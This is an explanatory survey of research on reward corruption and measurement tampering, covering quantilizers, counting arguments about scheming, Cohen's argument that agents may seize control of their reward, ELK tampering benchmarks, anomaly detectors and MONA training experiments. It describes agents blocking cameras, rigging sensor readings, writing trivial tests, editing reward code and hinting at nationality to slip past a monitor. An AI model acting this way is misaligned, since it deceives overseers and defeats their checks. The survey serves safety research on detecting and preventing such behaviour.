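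If nothing limits which states can be corrupt, no agent can do well in all environments. Every environment has a mirror image in which each state's true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards. An agent that does well in one environment therefore does badly in its mirror image. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes can't rule out that the reward for baking was the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

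They then make the problem easier by assuming that at most q states outside a known safe set can be corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. This last assumption means that at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on.

A maximizer can still have high regret under these assumptions. For example, 1,000 states outside the safe set might have observed rewards that run in even steps from 0.001 to 1. The agent explores, finds the state with an observed reward of 1 and stays there. But in one of the environments that fit these observations, corruption has swapped the observed rewards of the best and worst states, so the agent's chosen state has a true reward of only 0.001. The agent's regret is then 0.999, although the observed reward is correct in 998 of the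 1,000 states. In general, two corrupt states among n are enough for a regret of 1 − 1/n.

An agent that tries to maximize true reward, and treats observed reward only as evidence of it, can do just as badly. It gains nothing by deceiving itself, but its observations don't show which states are corrupt. It therefore seeks the observed reward that seems the best evidence of high true reward, which may come from a corrupt state.

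This worst case assumes that the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent will go to. If two corrupt states were placed at random among 1,000, a maximizer would probably miss them. In the paper's examples, however, the agent prefers the corrupt states because their rewards are inflated. A count of corrupt states leaves out this preference, so it is a poor predictor of where a maximizer will end up.

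A limit on the number of corrupt states becomes useful when the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the shower's reward only from inside the shower, so it has nothing to compare the faulty reading with. If a person in the kitchen can tell the robot what showering is worth, the robot has a second reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each of them either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. At most q of the observations can be wrong, so a majority vote is right. With q = 2, five states are enough. This guarantee depends on how many states the agent can check each reward from, not on the number of good states.

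### Random choice among the best options

Without second opinions, an agent can partly protect itself by optimizing less hard. A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, picks at random from the top options instead of taking the very best. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one with equal probability from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

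Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the corrupt share, which is about 0.968. Since good states are plentiful, at least 3.2% of the states, or about 32, reach this threshold. At worst one of these is corrupt and worth nothing, so the agent picks an honest state with a probability of at least 0.968 and then gets a reward of at least 0.968. Multiplying the two gives about 0.94, which leaves a regret of at most 0.06. The general bound is

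regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where n is the total number of states. The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads. It allows a regret of 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt, 0.53 if 10% are and 0.91 if half are.

Whether corrupt states outnumber good ones matters for a quantilizer, because the bound is helpful only if corrupt states are rare. If routes that raise only the measure far outnumber routes that achieve the goal, choosing randomly among the high-scoring options gives little protection. A maximizer's regret can be close to 1 whether corrupt states are rare or common.

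The result also depends on whether the agent samples from actions or from states. In another example from the paper, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the other actions lead to a single corrupt state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. If there are 99 of these other actions, corrupt options outnumber honest ones 99 to 1 when counted as actions, but there is one of each when counted as states. Two common ways of adding randomness are to favour actions in proportion to how good they look, and to take the best-looking action except for an occasional random one. Both leave the agent in the corrupt state nearly all the time, because a random action almost always leads there. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states picks the honest one half the time.

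The same difficulty arises when an agent can't stay in one state and has to choose among whole policies. A great many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, so sampling policies at random would mostly pick different ways of getting there. Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizer that samples only among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. It has to estimate the value of every policy first, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Applied to routes, their approach would mean counting independent sources of a high score, so 50 commands that overwrite the same log would count as one.

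### The dispute over counting arguments

AI safety researchers have debated this kind of inference for some time, mostly in connection with scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later for its own ends. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely ordinary training is to produce one. Part of his answer is a counting argument. A very wide range of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. Schemers are therefore more numerous among the possible AIs that do well in training, and without some further consideration one should expect training to produce a schemer.

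In the general pattern that *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes, a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith calls this version the "strict" counting argument and does not rely on it much. In *The counting argument for scheming*, he writes that it isn't yet clear to him how to make sense of the step from "more" to "probably". He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless somebody can explain why training would avoid all of them.

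Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. A neural network has to compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, while one that only memorizes its training examples can give almost any output on other inputs. By the counting argument, training should therefore nearly always produce memorizers. Among the functions that fit 992 examples of four-digit addition, those that fail on most new sums outnumber the rest so heavily that Belrose and Pope could not compute the proportion with standard software. Yet networks trained on these examples do generalize to new sums.

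Training can find the bad networks, too. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, yet most had parameter values similar to those of the good networks. Ordinary training instead reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who distinguishes only "it happens" from "it doesn't" gives every event a 50% chance. Dice land on each face equally often only because people make them that way. If every orientation of a falling die were equally likely, it would often end up standing on a corner. Turning a count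 into a probability requires a rule for how much probability each item gets, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to spread it uniformly over an AI's possible goals. They think the vague version of the argument fails for the same reason, since it counts "ways" that nobody has defined.

In reply, Carlsmith presents the hazy argument as a way to reason when one doesn't know which kinds of goals training favours. He separates it from arguments that start with a definite claim about training, such as that it favours simple goals and that schemers can have simpler ones. On this reading, the count is only a reason not to assume that training will hit a small target when nobody has explained why it should, and isn't meant to describe how training works. One could add that researchers know networks generalize because they have looked at many trained ones, and that someone guessing beforehand might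 reasonably have worried about memorizing.

Applied to routes, the strict argument is that an agent will probably take a measurement-side route because those routes outnumber the outcome route. Belrose and Pope's objection to this seems decisive. The argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to take any route, which is true only of the first of the four agents. If it were true of every model, all models given the same tasks would have the same exploit rate, and Thaman's results contradict this.

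If people can observe an agent's behaviour, they can weight each route by how often the agent tries it before further training. This is a better measure than the number of routes, and someone who knows these frequencies no longer needs the count. Suppose an agent does honest work in 97% of its attempts and divides the other 3% evenly among 60 exploits. The exploits outnumber honest work by 60 to 1 but have about a thirtieth of its weight.

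The hazy argument is stronger when applied to routes than to scheming, because the comparison with memorizing fits routes less well. A network that memorizes and one that generalizes get the same score on the training examples, so the score doesn't favour the memorizer, and other tendencies of training can determine which one results. An exploit, however, may score higher than an honest attempt, particularly on tasks that the agent often fails. Training then favours the exploit once the agent has tried it. How strongly it does so depends partly on what Carlsmith calls slack, the extent to which training allows behaviour that scores below the maximum. With little slack, training will soon change an agent that doesn't use a higher-scoring exploit. This difference in score is a good reason to expect exploits, but it would apply just as well if there were only one.

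The number of exploits still has some effect on whether the agent ever tries one. Suppose that an agent tries any given exploit about once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, and that training lasts for 1,000 runs. If only one exploit is available, the agent has about a 10% chance of trying it during training. If 20 are available, it has an 86% chance of trying at least one. But training for 20,000 runs with a single exploit also gives 86%. In this model, longer training can make up for having fewer exploits, so the number of exploits matters most when training is short.

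### Agents that go after the reward itself

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) predicts behaviour aimed at the measurement without counting routes. It considers an idealized agent that has to work out its goal from its observations. If the agent plays chess on a computer and gets a reward after each win, it might conclude that reward comes from winning, or that it comes from a memory cell in the computer that changes when it wins. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody touches the memory cell.

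The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by changing the cell, which produces reward if the second is correct. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because every reward the agent has received arrived through the cell. An agent that takes it seriously and can easily test it therefore has good reason to do so. When the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to control the cell and to stop people from interfering.

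Cohen lists the six assumptions behind this argument in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, which includes where its rewards come from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that the goal is the reward signal itself.
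4. Under either hypothesis, an experiment to tell the two apart costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to intervene, while the last two concern whether it would succeed against human resistance.

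Cohen acknowledges that each assumption can fail. The chess example probably violates the third. An agent that has seen only chess positions has a simple theory of its world in which winning produces reward, and it would need a much more complicated one to include computers and memory cells. He expects this protection to disappear for agents that work in the real world, because they have to model it anyway. Quantilizers avoid the second assumption, though he worries that they may not be very capable. The fourth becomes doubtful if the agent cares only about the near future, because even a brief experiment then uses up much of the time that matters to it. To make the fifth fail, he proposes sealing the agent and its human operator in a box together until a task is over. Still, if developers make no effort to avoid the assumptions, he gives only a 10% chance, which he calls optimistic, that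 every dangerously advanced agent they build would violate at least one.

Cohen's defence of the fourth assumption is a version of the argument about the easiest route. He points out that calling an experiment hard means claiming that no easier way of doing it exists anywhere in a vast space of possible actions, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with whoever claims this. His argument is persuasive if the difficulty of each experiment is largely independent of the others, but less so if they all face the same effective barrier. The box is meant to be such a barrier. Whether people could build one that stops a very capable agent is an engineering question that the size of the space doesn't settle.

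The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects an earlier step in the argument, the inference that an agent trained with reward will want reward. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he defends a claim he first made in 2022 about policy-gradient methods, which make an agent's actions more likely if they led to reward. Reward in such training strengthens whatever computations came before it. If a coding agent earned its rewards by reading error messages and editing the faulty function, training strengthens those habits. It need not make the agent care about the number that the training program stores. Turner therefore expects that agents trained this way won't primarily try to optimize the reward signal for its own sake.

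Cohen's essay treats this objection as a challenge to the first assumption and answers it. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the reward from its first attempts to find out what the game rewards, and then do more of that. He argues that an agent that performs well across many such settings must be deliberately optimizing reward, and that it would probably find the same strategy useful elsewhere.

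The example shows that a capable agent may need to model where reward comes from, but not that the agent would want reward from any source. A person can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by watching the score without wanting to edit it, because the score was only a clue to what counts as playing well. An agent with that attitude could know all about the memory cell and leave it alone. In classifying trained AIs, Carlsmith distinguishes those that value a part of the reward process for its own sake, those that pursue the goal the reward process specifies, and those that pursue something else that happened to earn reward. All three could score equally well in training and still behave differently when they have a chance to tamper.

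Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought agents would settle on their goals before they had any concept of reward, much as people care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

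He doesn't deny that models exploit their evaluations. He regards nearly all the known cases as "specification gaming", in which a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results into its program. An agent can do this without caring about reward. One reply to Turner's essay suggests that models like o3 want to "solve the task", but in a sense of "task" that is closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended, so tampering with the test code can count as solving it. Another doubts that whether an agent cares about reward matters much in practice, because both kinds of agent would act alike except where one could overwrite the reward value directly.

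An agent's aims matter when counting routes because they affect which routes are useful to it. An agent that wants the stored reward to be high could use any link in the chain from the program to the score. An agent that wants the tests to pass could exploit weak tests or edit the test files, but it would gain nothing from changing the number that a later step sends to the training program. An agent that wants a correct program has no use for any of the measurement-side routes, however many the graph contains.

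## Datasets of tampered and honest measurements

Finding out how often a high reading is false requires knowing what really happened in each case. With real coding agents this takes manual checking, and reviewers can't always decide, as the audit of 77 suspicious patches showed. Some researchers have therefore built datasets in which they know the outcome of every case and record the measurements separately. With these datasets, they can count cases rather than variables or routes.

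### A diamond in a vault

Much of this work builds on a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI controls the sensors and actuators in a vault and has to protect a diamond from theft. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge some of these predictions, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would be judged good. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop the thief, while another might tamper with the camera or leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, and the video could look the same in each case.

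Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on this because a sufficiently capable system might defeat all the sensors at once. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Their alternative is to get the missing information from the predictor. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a model to report such facts when people ask. The obvious method, training it on scenes that people fully understand, doesn't ensure honest answers about other scenes, because a model that reports what a person watching the video would believe fits the training scenes equally well. This difficulty underlies the impossibility theorem by Friedl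 and colleagues.

### Four datasets with known outcomes

Roger and colleagues built a benchmark based on the thought experiment. Each case consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome. In the trusted set, which represents situations people understand, every measurement agrees with the outcome, but in the untrusted set the measurements can be wrong. Researchers building a detector may use the texts and measurements from both sets, but not the true outcomes of the untrusted cases.

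A case in which all the measurements are positive is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The benchmark's score, called AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Roger and colleagues also train a probe on the true outcomes and treat its score as a ceiling for the other techniques.

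The diamond dataset consists of short Python programs. Each program has a vault, a list that starts out containing a diamond. "Protector" code runs first, then "robber" code, and either can add or remove objects or change how the vault works. Three measurements then check whether the highest shine in the vault is 5, whether the highest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

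For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some of them, the AI plans to forge the bank's website and transaction records instead of earning the money. GPT-4 also judged what an auditor would find on the website, in the records and in a phone call to the bank. The "true outcome", whether the money would really be there, is also GPT-4's opinion of how a fictional plan would turn out.

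The text-properties dataset is the most complicated. Each case contains a passage and a list of conditions, with changes that a language model should make to the passage if each condition holds. The question is whether the last condition holds. If it does, the model adds expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The three measurements test for positive emotions, predictions and film references. Earlier conditions can trigger similar changes, such as a reference to an action film, so all three measurements can be positive even when the last condition fails.

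The function-correctness dataset uses between five and ten tests to measure whether a program is correct. Its fake positives are cases of gaming, in which an incorrect program passes every test.

### One vault with three false readings

In one of the paper's examples from the diamond dataset, all the measurements fail together. The protector's code replaces the function that reports the vault's highest shine with one that always returns 5. It also puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list and replaces the vault's printed description with fixed text that mentions a diamond. The robber's code then removes the diamond, which is the last object in the list.

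All three measurements are now positive, but the vault contains only a rock. The shine reading comes from a rigged function and would be the same if the vault were empty. The hardness reading is accurate, but it measures the rock.

All three measurements must agree, so the three changes form a single minimal sufficient set. The set combines tampering with something closer to gaming, because the rock merely gives the same result as a diamond on a hardness test.

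### What the proportions can show

Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for the actions in the diamond dataset and divided them into 29 easy and 76 hard ones. They chose the easy templates so that programs made only from them never get positive measurements without the diamond. Programs that use hard templates can. The 2.6 to 1 ratio of hard to easy templates doesn't necessarily mean that the ways to fool the measurements outnumber the honest ways by that much, because it counts templates rather than programs.

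But the number of templates doesn't give the number of routes, because the templates yield thousands of different actions when filled in, and each program combines between four and nine actions. An action from a hard template may do nothing to the measurements in one program and complete a fake positive in another. The number of hard templates also reflects what the researchers wanted to study, and someone interested in honest ways of guarding a diamond could have written 76 templates for those.

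The proportions of real and fake positives are also artificial, because Roger and colleagues resampled the programs to get the mix they wanted. In the untrusted training cases, real positives outnumber fake ones four to one. The table shows the mix in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Fake positives in training | Real positives in training | Fake positives in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (untrusted cases) | 10% | 40% | 40% |
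| Generated stories (all cases) | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Text properties (all cases) | 2% | 20% | 21% |
| Function correctness (untrusted cases) | 5% | 40% | 40% |

Roger and colleagues used fewer fake positives in the training sets than in most of the validation sets because they don't expect fake positives to be common in reality. Most validation sets contain more because they are used to score the detectors, and the score depends on fake positives. The data can't confirm the assumption that fake positives are uncommon in reality.

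Even before resampling, the mix of programs would show only how often code assembled at random from these templates fools three measurements, not how often an agent searching for positive readings would.

### When both routes are active

A small change to the example with the rock makes it hard to classify. Suppose the robber takes the first object in the list instead of the last, so the rock disappears and the diamond stays. All three readings are positive and the outcome has occurred, so this is a real positive. Yet the shine reading and the printed description would have been positive even without the diamond. If the robber takes nothing, the rock stays too, and all three readings would have been positive even without the diamond.

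In that last case, the diamond and the tampering are each enough for a high reading. The reading would stay high if either one were removed, so asking what would have happened without one of them doesn't settle which was responsible. A count that puts each case under one heading needs a rule for such cases, and the result can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose that 100 programs have three positive readings, 30 because of the diamond alone, 10 because of tampering alone, and 60 with both causes present. Tampering is then sufficient in 70 cases but necessary in only 10.

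Such cases were common in the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues report that in 50% of the generated data, the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. This figure presumably covers the programs before resampling, since real positives make up less than half of the final training set. It includes programs with only one or two rigged measurements, where tampering alone would not have been enough, so the share in which both routes were complete must be smaller.

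Roger and colleagues keep these programs for training but exclude them from validation. A detector that looks for diamonds should rate them high, and one that looks for tampering should rate them low. Both kinds of detector could be useful in training an agent, because tampering gains the agent nothing if its reward depends on a diamond detector and reduces the agent's reward if it depends on a tampering detector. Excluding the programs keeps the validation set from penalizing either kind.

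The runs by real agents that Thaman scored as both correct and exploitative are just as hard to assign to one route.

### Traces of failed tampering

Roger and colleagues suggest that fake positives may differ from real ones in two ways that a detector could use. One is that failed tampering can leave evidence. If an agent rigs one of two cameras and fails to rig the other, the two pictures contradict each other. If it tries to guard the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty vault. People can notice a contradiction without knowing whether the diamond is there.

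A technique called probing for evidence of tampering uses this idea. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements from the text. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They then apply the probe to cases where all the measurements are positive. They hope the model represents successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering, so that a probe trained on the failures also recognizes the successes.

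The diamond dataset provides 3,000 untrusted cases with conflicting measurements, divided equally among the six possible patterns. With a real agent, the supply would depend on how good the agent is at tampering. Suppose the diamond is gone and the agent tampers with each of three sensors, succeeding each time with an independent probability p. Then

P(all three positive) = p³

P(conflicting readings) = 3p(1 − p)

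If p is 0.5, there are six conflicting cases for every fake positive. If p is 0.9, there is about one for every three fake positives, and if p is 0.99, about one for every 33. The diamond dataset has three conflicting cases for every two fake positives, which corresponds to p of about 0.73. Conflicting cases therefore become rare as the agent becomes more skilled. Adding independent sensors slows this decline. With ten sensors and p at 0.99, about one attempt in ten still leaves conflicting readings.

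Some kinds of tampering may never leave such traces, even when they fail. Roger and colleagues also point out that if a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, a partial failure by either side can leave contradictory pictures. A detector that looks for such contradictions may then be unable to tell an AI that protected the measurements from one that tampered with them.

The other proposed difference is why the measurements agree. In an honest case, one fact, the presence of the diamond, makes all three readings positive. In a fake positive, something else has to make them agree, such as the three separate changes in the rock example.

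Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to use this difference. Roger and colleagues train a model to predict each measurement separately and also to predict whether all of them are positive. They train the separate predictions on every case. For the combined prediction, they leave out the untrusted cases in which all the measurements are positive, the only cases where a full set of tricks could have succeeded. The combined prediction may then depend on whether the diamond is present, because training never rewards it for recognizing a successful combination of tricks.

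Roger and colleagues conclude that their original explanation probably doesn't account for the technique's success on the diamond dataset. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 there, while a simpler version that drops the untrusted all-positive cases from training scored 0.90.

They also tested two other techniques. Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that it will score the fake positives as least like the trusted ones. Probing after concept erasure first removes from the model's activations the information a linear classifier could use to tell whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases.

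### Results on the four datasets

All four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. With the main model that Roger and colleagues used, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing scored 0.91. In their results section, they describe all the techniques as far from the ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on the true outcomes. In their summary table and discussion, they describe the techniques as close to it. Both descriptions could be defended. The best reported score is at most 0.07 below the ceiling, since no score can exceed 1. But a score of 0.93 means that the probe ranks 7% of the pairs wrongly. If the ceiling were 0.99, that would be seven times as many errors as the probe trained on the true outcomes makes.

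The techniques worked about as well on programs that used action templates left out of training, which suggests that they hadn't just memorized particular tricks. But the scores also hardly changed when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. They take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns that have little to do with knowledge of Python. Such patterns could come from the way the programs were generated and be absent from real code.

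On the generated stories, probing for evidence of tampering again did best, but fell far short of a nearly perfect ceiling. Dirtiness probing and concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to give fake positives higher scores than real ones. In an easier version, where honest plans seldom sounded like tampering, probing for evidence and dirtiness probing both solved the task.

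Probing for evidence of tampering failed on another version of the stories, in which Roger and colleagues added a statement to each text about whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. It failed apparently because the probe learned to detect whether people would notice the tampering instead of whether there was any, and people don't notice successful tampering. Training an entire model to look for evidence of tampering, rather than a probe on top of the measurement predictor, worked much better and in some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

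On the text properties dataset, probing for evidence and dirtiness probing beat the baselines but didn't reach the ceiling. On the function correctness dataset, no new technique beat the simplest baselines. The models predicted its test results poorly, and even training on the true outcomes gave weak results.

Function correctness is the dataset most like the coding agent's situation, but there an honest mistake can leave the same traces as tampering. A program that passes six tests and fails two has conflicting measurements in either case. Such conflicts are strong evidence of tampering only if honest failures make all the measurements negative together. Ordinary software tests don't behave like this, because different tests check different parts of a program. These techniques are therefore better suited to detecting tampering with redundant sensors than to detecting the gaming of a collection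 of tests.

The proportion of fake positives also affects which technique works best. When Roger and colleagues varied it in the diamond dataset, probing for evidence and dirtiness probing stayed accurate throughout, but concept erasure did better when fake positives were common relative to real ones. Someone monitoring a real agent wouldn't know the proportion in advance.

The proportion of fakes matters even more to anyone who acts on a detector's warnings. Suppose a detector flags 80% of fake high readings and 20% of real ones. If half of all high readings are fake, 80% of its warnings are correct, but if only one in 20 is fake, about 17% are.

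### Tampering without an agent

No agent produced the tampering in these datasets to get a reward, and nothing in them was optimized to escape detection, so Roger and colleagues call them toy versions of measurement tampering. They left for later work the task of testing the techniques against agents trained to avoid actions that a detector would flag.

Such training could also remove the examples the best technique needs. An agent that loses reward whenever its measurements conflict has a reason to tamper completely or not at all. Its training runs might then contain many honest successes and complete fakes, but few contradictions for a probe to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to get more. People could construct examples of partial tampering, which is easier than defeating every sensor. Or developers could train a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for conflicting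 measurements and let it tamper in a separate environment where it can do less damage. Both methods assume that the resulting examples resemble the tampering the real agent would do.

### Looking for the normal reason

The diamond and positive readings always occur together in the trusted cases, so a detector trained only on those cases could learn to detect either one. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this a complete spurious correlation in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and propose learning a set of concepts to deal with it.

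The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using the trusted cases differently, to find out why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera when there is no tampering. For example, the picture might be stable because the camera records light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A detector then checks whether the same explanation applies to each new forecast that shows a diamond. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the explanation no longer applies, even if the fake is identical down to the last atom, because the unchanged picture now has a different cause.

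If this worked, the number of ways to tamper with the measurement would hardly matter. A detector would need an explanation of honest success and could treat everything else as suspicious, including tricks nobody had thought of. The difficulty would then be that honest success can also happen in many ways. An AI that stops a new kind of burglary with a new kind of defence may keep the diamond on camera for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. A detector with a narrow definition of the normal reason would flag this honest success, and broadening the definition might let some tampering through.

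The proposal also depends on a precise definition of an explanation of a model's behaviour, which the Alignment Research Center didn't have when it described the idea in 2022. Experiments have therefore used simpler methods that measure how unusual a model's internal activity is without explaining it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a large variety of such detectors. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted the detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with names from the first group. The detectors then had to recognize the use of the faulty rule on harder questions, with names that hadn't appeared in their training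 data.

An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether Alice was missing from the prompt. With more names, detection became harder, often much harder, on most of the datasets Johnston and colleagues compared. So high scores on constructed data can come from a clue the researchers left in by accident.

The results depended heavily on the task. On arithmetic, the detectors' average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. On judging the sentiment of a text, the averages were 0.49 and 0.53. The population data was unintentionally flawed in that the correct answers were almost all "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard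 ones. This flaw was the same for both models, so it can't by itself explain why detection worked for Mistral but failed for Llama.

No detector did well across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may already be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. Their faulty rules were simple and artificial, and as in the benchmark by Roger and colleagues, no model had been trained to hide what it was doing. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to tell whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

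## Training experiments in which tampering is possible

In a training experiment, unlike in the constructed datasets, an agent can gain from tampering. Researchers leave open at least one way to cheat, reward the agent for a high reading, and separately record whether it did the task. They can then see which way of getting a high reading becomes more common with training, and they can block one way and train again to find out why.

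### Early experiments

In a grid world that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. It can water them one at a time or step on a square with a bucket, which makes them all look watered. Standard learning algorithms learned to use the bucket, which takes less work and gives the highest possible reading.

In 2020 another DeepMind group built REALab, a simulated world in which the agent's feedback passes through objects that the agent can move. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to move them. In the group's remedy, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, and a supervisor judges the other.

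Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 and tampering 0, but while the agent tampers, the channel delivers a 2 whatever the supervisor said. In ordinary training, tampering gets a 2 and honest work gets a 1, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers with probability q, the average feedback on each action is

honest work: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2

tampering: (1 − q) × 0 + q × 2

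The false 2 raises both averages by the same amount, so the average for honest work remains higher by 1 − q. The agent can still tamper, but doing so no longer makes it more likely to tamper again. This works only if the tampering affects feedback on all actions equally. An agent that could raise only the feedback on tampering would still gain from doing so.

Later experiments used language models. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, at first through flattery, and then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that set its reward. The model rarely edited the code. Training had never rewarded such edits, so the low rate shows how far the earlier habits carried over, not what would have happened if training had gone on to reinforce the edits.

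### A camera, a set of tests and a loan application

The camera experiment by Farquhar and colleagues uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked gets a reward of 1. An agent that first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight can get both boxes into the hole for a reward of 2. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps subtract at most 0.5. Blocking the camera therefore always earns a higher reward if the agent has time to get both boxes in.

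*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the published training runs. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, in which an overseer's judgement takes the place of later rewards, it blocked the camera and scored twice in 0% of cases and did the task as intended in 99.9%. The grid and its routes were the same for both methods.

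Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, and found that longer planning made camera-blocking more common. In a version with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view, depending on the setup. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning to cheat. A way of cheating that takes more steps is harder to learn, even though the number of ways to cheat is unchanged.

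MONA could have worked only by keeping the agent from ever trying to block the camera. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked it. The agent stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. So in this grid, changing what was rewarded in training was enough to stop the blocking, even in an agent that already knew the exploit.

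The overseer in these runs had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with a trained classifier, and the best such agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because the agent had hardly learned to push boxes, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the classifier makes a safe overseer.

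In a second experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that did sort the list and was only eight characters longer. The reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character, so the extra length reduced the reward by 0.016. Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty probably made the effect stronger.

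Both models tried such strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The starting point may have helped, since the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. MONA also leaves one shortcut open here, because the model can see the tests when it writes its program and could copy the expected answers into the code in a single step.

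In the third experiment, a model summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers chose the "correct" decisions so that they always agreed with nationality but agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model scores 1 for a matching decision and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model averaged more than this. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

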